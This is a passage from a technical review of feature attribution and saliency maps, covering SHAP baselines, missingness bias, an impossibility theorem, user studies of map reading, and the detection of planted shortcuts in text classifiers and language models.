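The 50% threshold is strict, since the large box covers only 2.4% of the image and could stand out clearly with a smaller share of the score. Some of the conditional rules depend on a box being absent, and maps rarely show absence. But neither point explains why irrelevant objects often received more of the score than relevant ones. Under the complex rules, this happened in most of the combinations the researchers examined.

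### The reference input and the meaning of "removed"

Every method that compares an image with a version lacking some feature needs a definition of "lacking". Sarpong and Commey list several common references, including all zeros, the dataset average, samples from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. With SHAP, the choice of reference can determine whether a feature that the model ignores gets any credit.

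In a hypothetical dataset, half of the radiographs have both a hospital tag and a cloudy lung, and the other half have neither. The model's output depends only on the lung and is 1 if it is cloudy and 0 if not. To compute Shapley values for a radiograph with both, SHAP uses the model's average output when the tag is kept and the lung is replaced. Drawing the replacement lung at random from the whole dataset gives an average of 0.5. Drawing it only from radiographs with a tag gives 1, because all of them have cloudy lungs.

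| How SHAP fills in the unknown feature | Score for the lung | Score for the tag |
|---|---|---|
| From the whole dataset | 0.5 | 0 |
| From radiographs that match the known feature | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the second option, the tag gets half the credit even though the model doesn't use it, so an engineer who saw this map would suspect a shortcut that exists in the data but not in the model. The first option avoids this error, but it requires running the model on radiographs with a tag and a clear lung, which don't exist in the dataset.

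LIME and SHAP also give the model unfamiliar inputs when they cover parts of an image with black patches. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a network that correctly detected a tumour in a complete brain scan. When the researchers covered only areas unrelated to the tumour, leaving it visible, the network changed its answer to "healthy". Across many scans the errors were mainly in this direction, even when the researchers avoided covering the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

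A network's reaction to the black patches themselves is called missingness bias. If a black patch lowers the tumour score wherever it is placed, LIME will credit every part of the image with supporting the tumour diagnosis. The map then includes the network's reaction to black patches as well as its use of the image content they cover.

To measure the bias, researchers cover patches at random and compare how often the model predicts each class before and after. If pₖ is the share of complete images that the model assigns to class k and qₖ is the share of covered images, then

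bias = Σₖ qₖ · ln(qₖ / pₖ)

If the model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 90% of the covered ones, the bias is 0.1 · ln(0.2) + 0.9 · ln(1.8) = 0.37. Some of that change may be correct, because covering a tumour should make a scan look healthier. The bias is zero if the shares don't change, even if equal numbers of scans switch from tumour to healthy and from healthy to tumour.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheap correction that leaves the network as it is. It takes the network's list of class scores, z, and replaces it with

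R(z) = Wz + b

The correction fits a matrix W and a vector b so that the corrected prediction for a covered image matches the network's prediction for the complete one. With two classes, there are only six numbers to fit. The correction reduced the bias, and fitting a separate one for each proportion of covered patches worked better. With the correction, the parts of the brain scans that LIME and SHAP ranked highest also better preserved the original prediction on their own.

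Part of that improvement may be built in, because the researchers fitted the correction to restore the original prediction on covered images. In some of those images the covered part was the tumour itself, so the correction pushes the model towards "tumour" with no tumour in view. The new map also explains the network together with its correction, so an engineer who plans to deploy the network alone would be inspecting a slightly different model.

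### When methods disagree

Methods define removal and importance differently, so they often rank the features of the same input differently. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

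A small example shows what such a value can mean in practice. One method ranks five regions of a radiograph in the order tag, lung, heart, border, diaphragm. Another ranks them lung, heart, border, tag, diaphragm. The tag has moved by three places and three other regions by one each, so the rank correlation is

1 − 6 · (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / (5 · 24) = 0.4

An engineer who used the first method would investigate the tag, while one who used the second might never notice it.

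Two maps can disagree without either being wrong, because the methods may measure different things, as the gradient and Integrated Gradients did in the two-feature model. Agreement isn't much reassurance either, because methods can share an error. The gradient, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all assign importance to a suppressor, so an engineer who ran all four would see the same misleading corner highlighted in each map. People can also manipulate maps to hide what a model relies on.

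### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some questions about a model can't be answered reliably from maps made by methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

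The user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves a short distance δ from its present value. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can take values beyond this short range, and the baseline includes some of them. A black baseline normally meets this condition for a bright pixel.
2. The possible models include ones that behave in any way the user might ask about within the range and follow straight-line segments outside it. Networks built from ReLU units can do this if they are large enough.

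The user looks at the feature's score and decides between two hypotheses, such as "the output changes" and "the output stays the same". Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a change that exists, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting that there is none. Both refer to the worst case over all the possible models. The theorem states that, for any way of making the decision from the map,

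specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin would reach 0.5 for both, so the map is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. The result applies to identifying spurious features, which the paper defines as telling whether small changes to a feature affect the output. It also applies to recourse, where a person wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would improve a result such as a loan decision.

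The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. For example, suppose a model f has a single feature t, the contrast of a hospital tag, which is 1 in the input and 0 in the baseline. Completeness then forces the score for t to equal f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Behaviour for t between 0.8 and 1.2 | f(1) | f(0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Constant | 1 | 0 | 1 |
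| B | Rises with t | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Constant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | Rises with t | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Model D starts at 1, falls to 0.8 at t = 0.8 and then rises again. A model with a score of either 0 or 1 may or may not respond to small changes, because the score depends partly on the model's behaviour at the baseline, t = 0, which has nothing to do with its behaviour near t = 1.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it gives the right answer for small enough changes. But when the output has levelled off, the gradient can be zero for a tag whose removal would change the prediction.

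The theorem also concerns the effect of fading the tag slightly, whereas the engineer usually wants to know what happens if she removes it completely. For the four models above, the score f(1) − f(0) measures the effect of removal exactly, provided that t = 0 means no tag. With several features, the score can be wrong about removal too, as the Integrated Gradients score was for the earlier model that needed both a tag and a cloudy lung.

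A worst case can also be too rare to matter, so Bilodeau and colleagues looked at averages over simple models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 the score and the model's slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. But the frequency depends on the baseline. For n = 2, if the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6, the signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. With a single baseline at 0.8, they differ only when a is between 0.5 and 0.56, which happens 2% of the time. The proposition's conditions allow this second baseline, so it seems to need a further condition, such as a baseline mean of zero.

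Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image experiments treated each pixel as a separate feature and tested small changes to it. People who look for shortcuts examine larger regions, so these results are weaker evidence about whether a map can reveal a tag.

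*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead.

### Asking the model directly

The theorem limits what anyone can infer from a map, but the engineer can also change the feature and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many tries this takes if the output can't change faster than some known rate L. She picks n random values of the feature within the distance δ and reports a change if the output differs for any of them. If the output never changes, she will never report a change. If it changes by at least ε somewhere, the probability that she detects this is at least

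1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

This is because an output that changes at a rate of at most L can't jump to ε and back instantly. It has to differ over a stretch about 2ε/L wide, and each random value has a 2ε/(Lδ) chance of landing there. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that chance is 0.4 per try, so five tries give a 92% probability of detection.

Direct queries work because they measure the behaviour in question, whereas a complete map mixes that behaviour with behaviour at the baseline. The limit on L does not explain the difference, because the impossibility theorem still holds for models within that limit.

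The number of evaluations needed grows quickly with the number of features that may have to change together. For ten pixels, the chance that one random try lands in the right place is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that detecting the change with over 90% probability would take roughly 20,000 evaluations. An engineer who already suspects the tag doesn't need this search, because she can add or remove the whole tag at once.

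## How people read the maps

An engineer can add or remove a tag only if she suspects it, and that suspicion usually comes from reading a map. When she sees a bright patch in the corner of a knee radiograph, she has to decide what the patch contains, whether a model that grades arthritis should be using it, and whether the model does the same on radiographs she hasn't looked at. She can get any of these wrong even if the map is correct.

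### Naming and judging the marked region

People can easily name the marked region when the map covers one whole object. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects and said which object the model was focusing on. Each person saw 31 heatmaps, including one that closely matched its object and served as an attention check, and 98% of people got that one right.

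Maps are harder to read when the model responds to a property of the highlighted region. If a map marks a fox's ears, the classifier may be responding to how pointed they are or how broad they are at the base. Colin and colleagues suspected that this was why maps hadn't helped people with the two kinds of fox. They used software that approximates human judgements of similarity to measure how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Maps helped less when the regions looked more alike, and the fox regions looked very similar under all six methods. But the comparison covered only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

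Readers may also use their expectations to interpret what a map leaves unexplained. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise the cat or horse in 14 photographs. For each photograph, everyone saw 12 similar ones with the network's answers, and half of the participants also saw saliency maps for those 12. Participants then listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 84% of the features they named were things a map can mark on the animal, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% without maps. People with maps mentioned the background and colour less often. The researchers warn that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting. They did not establish which features the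 network really used, so we don't know which group had the better list.

People with maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them, a difference that was just statistically significant. The gain seems to come from cases where the network was wrong. The paper gives two sets of figures for these cases, which fit together if one covers all participants and the other only those with maps. On that reading, maps raised accuracy from about 30% to 44% when the network had missed an animal, and from about 45% to 49% when it had detected one that wasn't there, though the study was not designed to compare kinds of mistake. All four figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing. People expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43%, and the maps did not fully correct that expectation.

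Readers need to know the subject to judge whether the model should use a feature. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, gave 18 machine-learning practitioners an hour each to decide whether a classifier for ten bird species was ready for use. The researchers had planted several faults, such as a cactus that appeared in every training photograph of one woodpecker species and in no others. A cactus is plainly not part of a bird, but judging a network that recognises pine grosbeaks by their red colour requires knowing that the males are red and the females are yellow. The practitioners were not bird experts and had trouble picking out meaningful features from the maps alone, so they also used written labels and notes on what an expert would look for.

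### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A reader who has only the image and the map can judge whether the map is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to the model, and may take a plausible map for a faithful one. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes this error as confirmation bias. If the map highlights the object, people conclude that the network uses the object and that the attribution method works, even if the network uses something else.

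Suppose the engineer thinks it equally likely that her model uses the knee joint or the tag. Suppose also that her method highlights the joint on 90% of maps if the model uses the joint, and on 60% if it uses the tag. A map with a bright joint then raises the probability that the model uses the joint from 50% to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

If she assumed the map was faithful, she would consider the question settled. She learns more from a map that leaves the joint dark, because the probability that the model uses the tag then rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 80%.

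*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, describes an experiment with a similar asymmetry. Maps helped people recognise that a model relied on an artefact, but were less helpful for recognising that a model did not. In another experiment in the review, well-placed maps led people to agree with a classifier whether it was right or wrong.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 people. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, participants saw four predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation but no class name, and had to choose the correct one. They chose correctly only about 40% of the time,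 compared with 25% for guessing. Only two of the four methods produce heatmaps, so these figures describe visual explanations in general.

Studies that ask people which maps they like or trust mostly measure plausibility. In *AIM* (2025), 107 people compared Grad-CAM maps from an ordinary network with maps from one modified to focus on relevant regions, and chose the modified network's map 70.7% of the time. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. A model that relied on a hospital tag could do well on both measures if the attribution method happened to highlight the joint.

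A faithful map isn't necessarily useful. A complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to predict the network's answers. Colin and colleagues compared each saliency method's score on a deletion test, a common measure of faithfulness, with how much the method helped people. The relationship was weak and, if anything, negative.

### When the prediction outweighs the map

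People usually see a map together with the model's prediction, and may pay more attention to the prediction. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 people, who each guessed the ages of about ten faces in photographs. Participants were randomly assigned to groups of about 83. Some groups saw an accurate network's predictions, with or without a map. The map came from the same network, from a second network that had learned to use the brightness of the background, or from a program that drew random blotches away from the face.

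| What people saw | Average error in years | Rating of the maps (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Prediction | 8.4 | – |
| Prediction and its own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Prediction and the second network's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Prediction and a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The maps made no significant difference to accuracy or trust. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's prediction. One participant who saw random maps noticed that the network had done a poor job of finding the face, but explained that "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it".

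This result is less alarming than it looks. The predictions came from a good network, so people lost little by ignoring a random map. The rating question asked both whether the maps were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable, and a map with a blotch on a wall may be easy to understand without seeming reasonable. The experiment also did not rule out that random maps moved people's guesses away from the prediction by as much as 1.5 years. Even so, obviously wrong maps did not clearly make people distrust predictions that seemed right. This matters because a model that relies on a shortcut gives mostly correct predictions on ordinary test data. In the 54-person study described earlier, Adebayo and colleagues also found that people relied mainly on the predictions.

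A map can also make a wrong prediction more persuasive. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found that showing people maps helped them classify ImageNet photographs no more than showing them the most similar training images. People who used a classifier and its maps to tell dog breeds apart did worse than the classifier alone. Müller suggests that people who don't know the objects in a picture tend to accept the prediction once they see a map. She also cites a medical study in which maps led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images.

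### From a few maps to the whole model

Engineers have to generalise from the maps of individual images. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that repeated surprises with a similar cause can help them recognise a wider weakness. But in the bird study, some practitioners generalised too soon, forming a hypothesis from very few images and proposing a correction without checking more. One decided from a few images that the model relied too much on colour for most species. This practitioner then found other images that seemed to confirm the idea, but didn't work out which colours and species were affected or look for other faults.

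Others assumed that the map marked good features when the model classified a bird correctly and the cause of the error when it didn't. If the model uses the cactus for every woodpecker, people who read the maps this way will accept the cactus as a good feature whenever the answer is right. The practitioners mostly began with the model's errors, and did not consider that correct predictions might rely on shortcuts unless the researchers prompted them or they came across one by chance.

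Choosing examples by hand leads to the same problem in published research. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) points out that papers often promote an attribution method with examples that agree with human understanding, and Kim, Meister and colleagues also criticise arguments based on a few examples. Suppose a method highlights the object on only 30% of images. The chance that four randomly drawn images all have good maps is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, so four good maps from a random draw would be strong evidence that the method succeeds on more than 30% of images. But an author who can choose from 100 images will have about 30 good maps, so a figure showing the best four gives almost no information about the rest.

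The same is true of a striking map that seems to reveal a shortcut. An engineer who wants to know how common the problem is should choose the images before she sees their maps, and report how many she read. Alqaraawi and colleagues found very little research on which images people should examine. *Shared Interest* (2022) suggests sorting all the images by how well the model's reasoning, as shown by the maps, matches a person's. This shows how often a pattern occurs, but it still ranks maps by plausibility, so a network that recognises fire engines only by their colour could get a good score on every image.

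### Where maps helped people

Müller's review covers 68 studies, 47 of which compared people who had maps with people who had no explanation. Maps helped in at least one respect in 26 of these, made no difference in 33 and did harm in 14. These counts overlap because one study can have several results. The benefits were most consistent when people were looking for a model's faults or biases, which is the engineer's task.

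The evidence for this is still thin. Müller cites eight publications, including two that interviewed or observed developers at work. Three others used images of wolves and huskies, where the shortcut is unusually easy to see. She also counts both studies by Adebayo and colleagues as showing a benefit, although people with maps did not firmly reject the shortcut model. They rated it only slightly lower, which is not enough for an engineer to decide whether to deploy a model.

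The task explains much of the difference between the positive and negative results. Maps helped most when knowing which part of the input the model used was enough to solve the problem.

| Study and task | What people needed to know | Effect of the maps |
|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues, wolves and huskies | Whether the classifier used the animal or the background | Clear benefit with three of six methods |
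| Colin and colleagues, foxes | Which detail of two similar animals mattered | No benefit |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues, cats and horses | Which animals the network would recognise | Small benefit |
| Chu and colleagues, ages | How old a face looks | No significant benefit |
| Nguyen and colleagues, dog breeds | Which breed a dog belongs to | Harm, compared with the classifier alone |

Colin and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the maps helped only by making people pay more attention. They gave another group maps that highlighted conspicuous parts of each photograph without using the classifier. On wolves and huskies, this group did slightly worse than people with no maps. Each of the 242 participants saw only one kind of explanation, so the benefit can't come from seeing the same photographs twice, as it might have in the original wolf study.

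It is less clear how much expertise helps. Only about 15% of the studies in Müller's review recruited experts in AI or in the subject of the images. In the bird study, about two-thirds of the practitioners searched successfully, and on average they found 3.5 faults and suitable corrections. Balayn and colleagues did not test a group without maps, and the practitioners also had lists of the model's most important features and a table of its errors, so we can't say how much the maps contributed. Practitioners with little computer vision experience generally found fewer faults, and some did not know where to start. But three of the seven most experienced also found fewer than two faults, because they did not want to search by examining the model's features. Hearing how others had used the explanations was enough to help those who struggled.

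People who know that something may be wrong, as the bird practitioners did, have a reason to search but may still not know what to look for. In the 200-person study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants with maps did not reject the defective model even after a general warning about shortcuts. In the wolf and husky study, nobody told participants about the background, but half of the photographs showed the model's mistakes, which made the pattern easier to work out.

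These experiments used few maps, 15 for wolves and huskies and about ten for the faces. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose 12 examples per question because people in their pilot studies tended to look at only a random subset when there were too many. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how well a person would read the 299 maps that can be needed to find a rare shortcut. Müller reports that maps can slow people down and overload them, even experts.

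People generally did better when an explanation also showed what the model had detected in the marked region, for instance with similar images from the dataset. Müller found such combinations more helpful than plain maps in all the studies that compared them. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) studies a task close to the engineer's, but with concepts instead of maps. Its models first score a set of concepts and then compute their answer from those scores, and computer science graduate students mark which concepts are spurious. The students can judge each concept once for the whole model instead of inferring it image by image.

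## Text classifiers and language models

When the input is text, a map scores each token, which is a word or a piece of a word. This makes the map easier to work with in one way, because a reader can tell exactly what is highlighted and an engineer can delete or replace a word in seconds.

Many shortcuts in text involve more than one word. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work on classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive. If a review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", the classifiers largely ignored the rest. The "3" is not evidence on its own, and neither are the same four words in another order. A map with one score per token can highlight all four words, but it can't show that they matter only together. A classifier can also rely on the length of a text, in which case no particular word is responsible.

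### One map for every word of an answer

One map of the class score is enough to explain a text classifier's answer. A language model chooses each token of its answer separately, from a new set of scores, so a full explanation needs one map per output token.

The table shows how this affects the earlier estimate of 299 maps for a shortcut that a reader would notice on 1% of them, at 30 seconds per map.

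| Output | Maps per input | Maps for 299 inputs | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class | 1 | 299 | 2.5 hours |
| An answer of 20 tokens | 20 | 5,980 | 50 hours |
| An answer of 200 tokens | 200 | 59,800 | 498 hours |

The maps also get longer, because each output token is added to the input for the next one. With a prompt of 100 tokens, the map for the first output token has 100 scores and the map for the 200th has 299. An engineer could instead make one map for the probability of the whole answer, but it would combine the scores for the one or two output words she cares about with the scores for all the others.

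### Planted words

Bastings and colleagues tested whether maps rank a planted shortcut at the top. They used three collections of English texts: single sentences from film reviews, longer film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They added made-up words, here called A, B and C, according to one of three rules:

- **Single word:** A means one label and B means the other.
- **Word in context:** A or B decides the label, but only if C is also in the text.
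- **Ordered pair:** A and B both appear, and whichever comes first decides the label.

The texts with a shortcut made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-word rules, the researchers also put single made-up words into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that one word alone didn't predict the label.

They then checked that the models used the rule. On test texts where only the shortcut determined the label, models trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points.

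To score a map, they took its k highest-ranked tokens, where k is the number of words in the shortcut, and computed

precision = (shortcut words among the top k) / k

A random ranking of a 20-token sentence would score about 0.05 for a single word. The table shows the reported values averaged over the three collections. BERT is a language model that processes the whole text at once, and an LSTM is an older kind of network that processes words one after another.

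| Method | LSTM: single word | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single word | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
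| LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first two rows use the same gradient but reduce it to a score differently. A network represents each token as a list of hundreds of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a list, which can be scored by its length as a vector or by its mean. For the list (3, −3), the length is √18 ≈ 4.2, but the mean is 0 because the positive and negative entries cancel. This cancellation probably explains why the mean did so badly. Bastings and colleagues say taking the mean also explains an earlier result by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, whose maps found single-word shortcuts in film reviews only 12% to 13% of the time.

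The best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM, so a method that works on one model may not work on another. Success on single words doesn't guarantee success on pairs either. For the LSTM, multiplying the gradient by the input always found a single word, but its precision for a word in context fell to 0.35 on the long reviews.

A precision of about 0.5 on a two-word shortcut often means that the map ranks one word at the top and the other far down. On the Wikipedia comments, a reader of the LSTM's gradient maps would have had to go down to the 13th-ranked token on average to see both words when the shortcut was an ordered pair, and to the 26th when it was a word in context. She would probably have concluded that the model relied on a single word.

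Settings also affected the other methods. Integrated Gradients did better on BERT when the baseline was the model's placeholder for a hidden word instead of a list of zeros, but using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. LIME improved when it used 1,000 altered texts instead of 100.

These results come from one training run per model, and they measure rankings, not what people notice. The made-up words would have looked strange to any reader, whereas a real shortcut such as "never" looks ordinary, so a reader could overlook it even at the top of the ranking.

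### Actor names in film reviews

About one in six training texts in that experiment contained the full shortcut. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a much rarer one. They took 24,862 short excerpts from film reviews and inserted one actor's name into a few positive reviews and another's into a few negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the reviews. The table shows its accuracy when 0.3% of the training reviews, or about 72, contained a planted name.

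| Test review | Name from positive reviews | Original name | Name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

Inserting the misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. When 1% of the training reviews had a planted name, the model misclassified every review with the misleading name. A shortcut can therefore have a large effect even when it is too rare to find by reading random reviews. An engineer who always recognised the name would need to read about 1,000 random training reviews for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and would need to see it several times to suspect anything.

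Eshuijs and colleagues also traced how the name affected the answer. They ran the model on the same review with the planted name and with a random name, then copied activations from one run into the other to see which parts of the model changed the answer. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and these heads picked up information about the name that earlier layers had added and pushed the model towards a label. Copying only this pathway's activations from the run with the negative name reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

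The researchers turned this into an attribution method, Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the heads that push hardest towards a label and gives each token the score

score = Σ (attention the head pays to the token) · (push towards the label that the token's information would give)

where the sum runs over the selected heads. If a head pays 60% of its attention to a name with a push of 5, the name gets 0.6 × 5 = 3. A word with a push of 4 that gets 10% of the attention scores only 0.4.

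By one measure, HTA and LIME separated planted names from random names about equally well, and both did better than Integrated Gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which helps when nobody knows where to set the threshold, and it needed only one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000. But the test compared scores only for names, so it doesn't show how often the planted name would stand out to someone reading the whole review.

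The researchers also used the heads to confirm and reduce the reliance. Switching the heads off reduced the average drop in accuracy from 30 points to 6 and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than one point. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that HTA could mislead in other cases. For example, a model may gather the meaning of a whole sentence at its final full stop, which HTA would then highlight.

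### Searching for cues without maps

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, replace most of the reading with a program that makes no maps at all. Their main test is a task in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The program works in four steps:

1. **Propose cues.** A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains *never*".
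2. **Check the data.** The program runs the code on the training sample and keeps cues that predict a label, then repeats the test on texts it had set aside.
3. **Look for reliance.** It takes texts that have the cue but whose correct label is not the one the cue predicts. If the classifier still chooses the predicted label more often than it does without the cue, the cue passes.
4. **Edit the text.** A language model rewrites texts to remove the cue and keep the meaning. Code confirms that the cue is gone, a second language model checks the meaning, and the program measures how the classifier's output changes.

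Suppose 1,000 sentence pairs contain "never" but are not contradictions, and the classifier calls 300 of them contradictions. If it makes the same mistake on only 8% of pairs without the word, "never" passes the third step. The difference could still have another cause, for example if sentences with "never" also tend to be longer. In the fourth step, the program might change "The shop never opens on Mondays" to "The shop is closed on Mondays". If the probability of a contradiction falls from 0.95 to 0.70, the change is

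Δp = 0.70 − 0.95 = −0.25

The program counts a cue as one the classifier relies on if the average fall is large enough and statistically significant.

It found ten cues in the training data, including negation, words shared by both sentences and the length of the second sentence. BERT relied on nine of them. RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, relied on six. One cue, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model relied on it. A search based only on correlations would have reported it as one of the strongest shortcuts.

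UNMASK automates noticing an oddity and putting it into words, the parts of a person's work that are hardest to do with maps. Because the cues are pieces of code, they can also describe things that no token can show. When Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first two steps on data about which chatbot answers people prefer, nine of the ten strongest cues in one part of the data concerned length or formatting instead of particular words. They did not test a model on this data, so these are only correlations.

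But a person still has to decide which cues are irrelevant to the task, because the program can't do this reliably. On a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, it confirmed ten cues. Six of them involved words for identity groups, which should not make a comment toxic, but another was derogatory language, which is reasonable evidence of toxicity.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested film reviews, where the strongest cues were words such as those expressing praise or dislike. The program found no reliance on any of the 13 cues it could test, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that the last step works. The result is less reassuring than it seems, because the edits had to preserve the opinion. They presumably replaced one word of praise with another, and if a classifier relied entirely on such words, its output would hardly change.

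The search can also miss rare cues, because it used 5,000 texts per task and discards cues that occur in too few of them. A name in 0.3% of reviews would appear in about 15 of those texts. The search can't find a shortcut that nobody could write as a short test, such as a writing style. The edits also often removed several cues at once, so Δp may overstate the effect of each. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 left the text's correct label unchanged.

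### Judging the features inside a text classifier

In SHIFT, a method that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced, people judge a classifier's internal features and remove the irrelevant ones. To avoid neurons that mix several concepts, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

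x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here vᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is how strongly it is active, b is a constant and ε is what the dictionary doesn't capture. Most fᵢ are zero for any given text, and the directions tend to be easier to interpret than neurons.

A feature's effect is the change in the classifier's performance when the feature's activation is set to zero. Testing thousands of features one by one would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects by averaging gradients, much as Integrated Gradients does. The result resembles an attribution map, but its scores are for internal features instead of words and cover a whole dataset instead of one text.

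The researchers tested SHIFT on short biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession. The search found 67 important features for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 46 for the larger Gemma-2-2B. The researchers read texts that activated each feature and judged 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46 irrelevant to profession. They set these features to zero, then retrained the classifier's final layer on the same biased data.

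The test data had equal numbers of men and women in both professions. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Model and version | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Pythia, features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Pythia, removed and retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Gemma, original | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
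| Gemma, features removed | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| Gemma, removed and retrained | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |

After retraining, both classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data, which reached 93.0% and 95.0%. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so it mattered which features people chose. The researchers could interpret almost no neurons, so they could not repeat the procedure with them.

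The experiment needed only 67 human judgements for one classifier and 46 for the other. But the people judging the features had built the dataset and knew that gender was the shortcut. The experiment doesn't show whether someone without that knowledge would have marked the same features.

Critics have also argued that the task was too easy to show that SHIFT is useful, because individual words reveal gender so clearly. They repeated the Pythia experiment but removed only the ten irrelevant features in the model's first layer of word representations, which respond to particular tokens such as "she". Accuracy was 85.6%, close to the 88.5% from removing all 55 irrelevant features, and accuracy on the worst group was 72.3%. Removing only the other 45 features gave 84% overall, but only 58.5% on the worst group.

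An even simpler method did better, reaching 93.7%. The critics deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training texts and trained a classifier on an early layer of Pythia. Deleting the words requires knowing that gender is the problem, which SHIFT is supposed to reveal, but a map that highlighted "she" in a few biographies would probably have revealed it here too. The criticism applies more to the test than to SHIFT. A harder test would use a shortcut that deleting words could not remove, such as a classifier's tendency to reward answers for agreeing with the user instead of for being correct.

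### Reading what a language model did

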